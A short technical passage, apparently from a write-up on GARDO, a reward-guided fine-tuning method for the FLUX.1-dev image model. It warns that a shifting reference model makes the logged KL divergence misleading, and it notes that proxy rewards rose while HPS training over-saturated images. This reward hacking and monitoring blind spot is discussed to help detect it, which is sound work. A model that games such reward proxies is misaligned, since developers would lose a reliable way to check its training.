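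GARDO changes its reference model during training, so the KL divergence in the training log no longer measures distance from the base model. Developers who use GARDO therefore need a separate, frozen copy of the base model for monitoring. They also need held-out rewards other than Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. Both scores rose when training on HPS over-saturated FLUX.1-dev's images, so GARDO might not flag such images.
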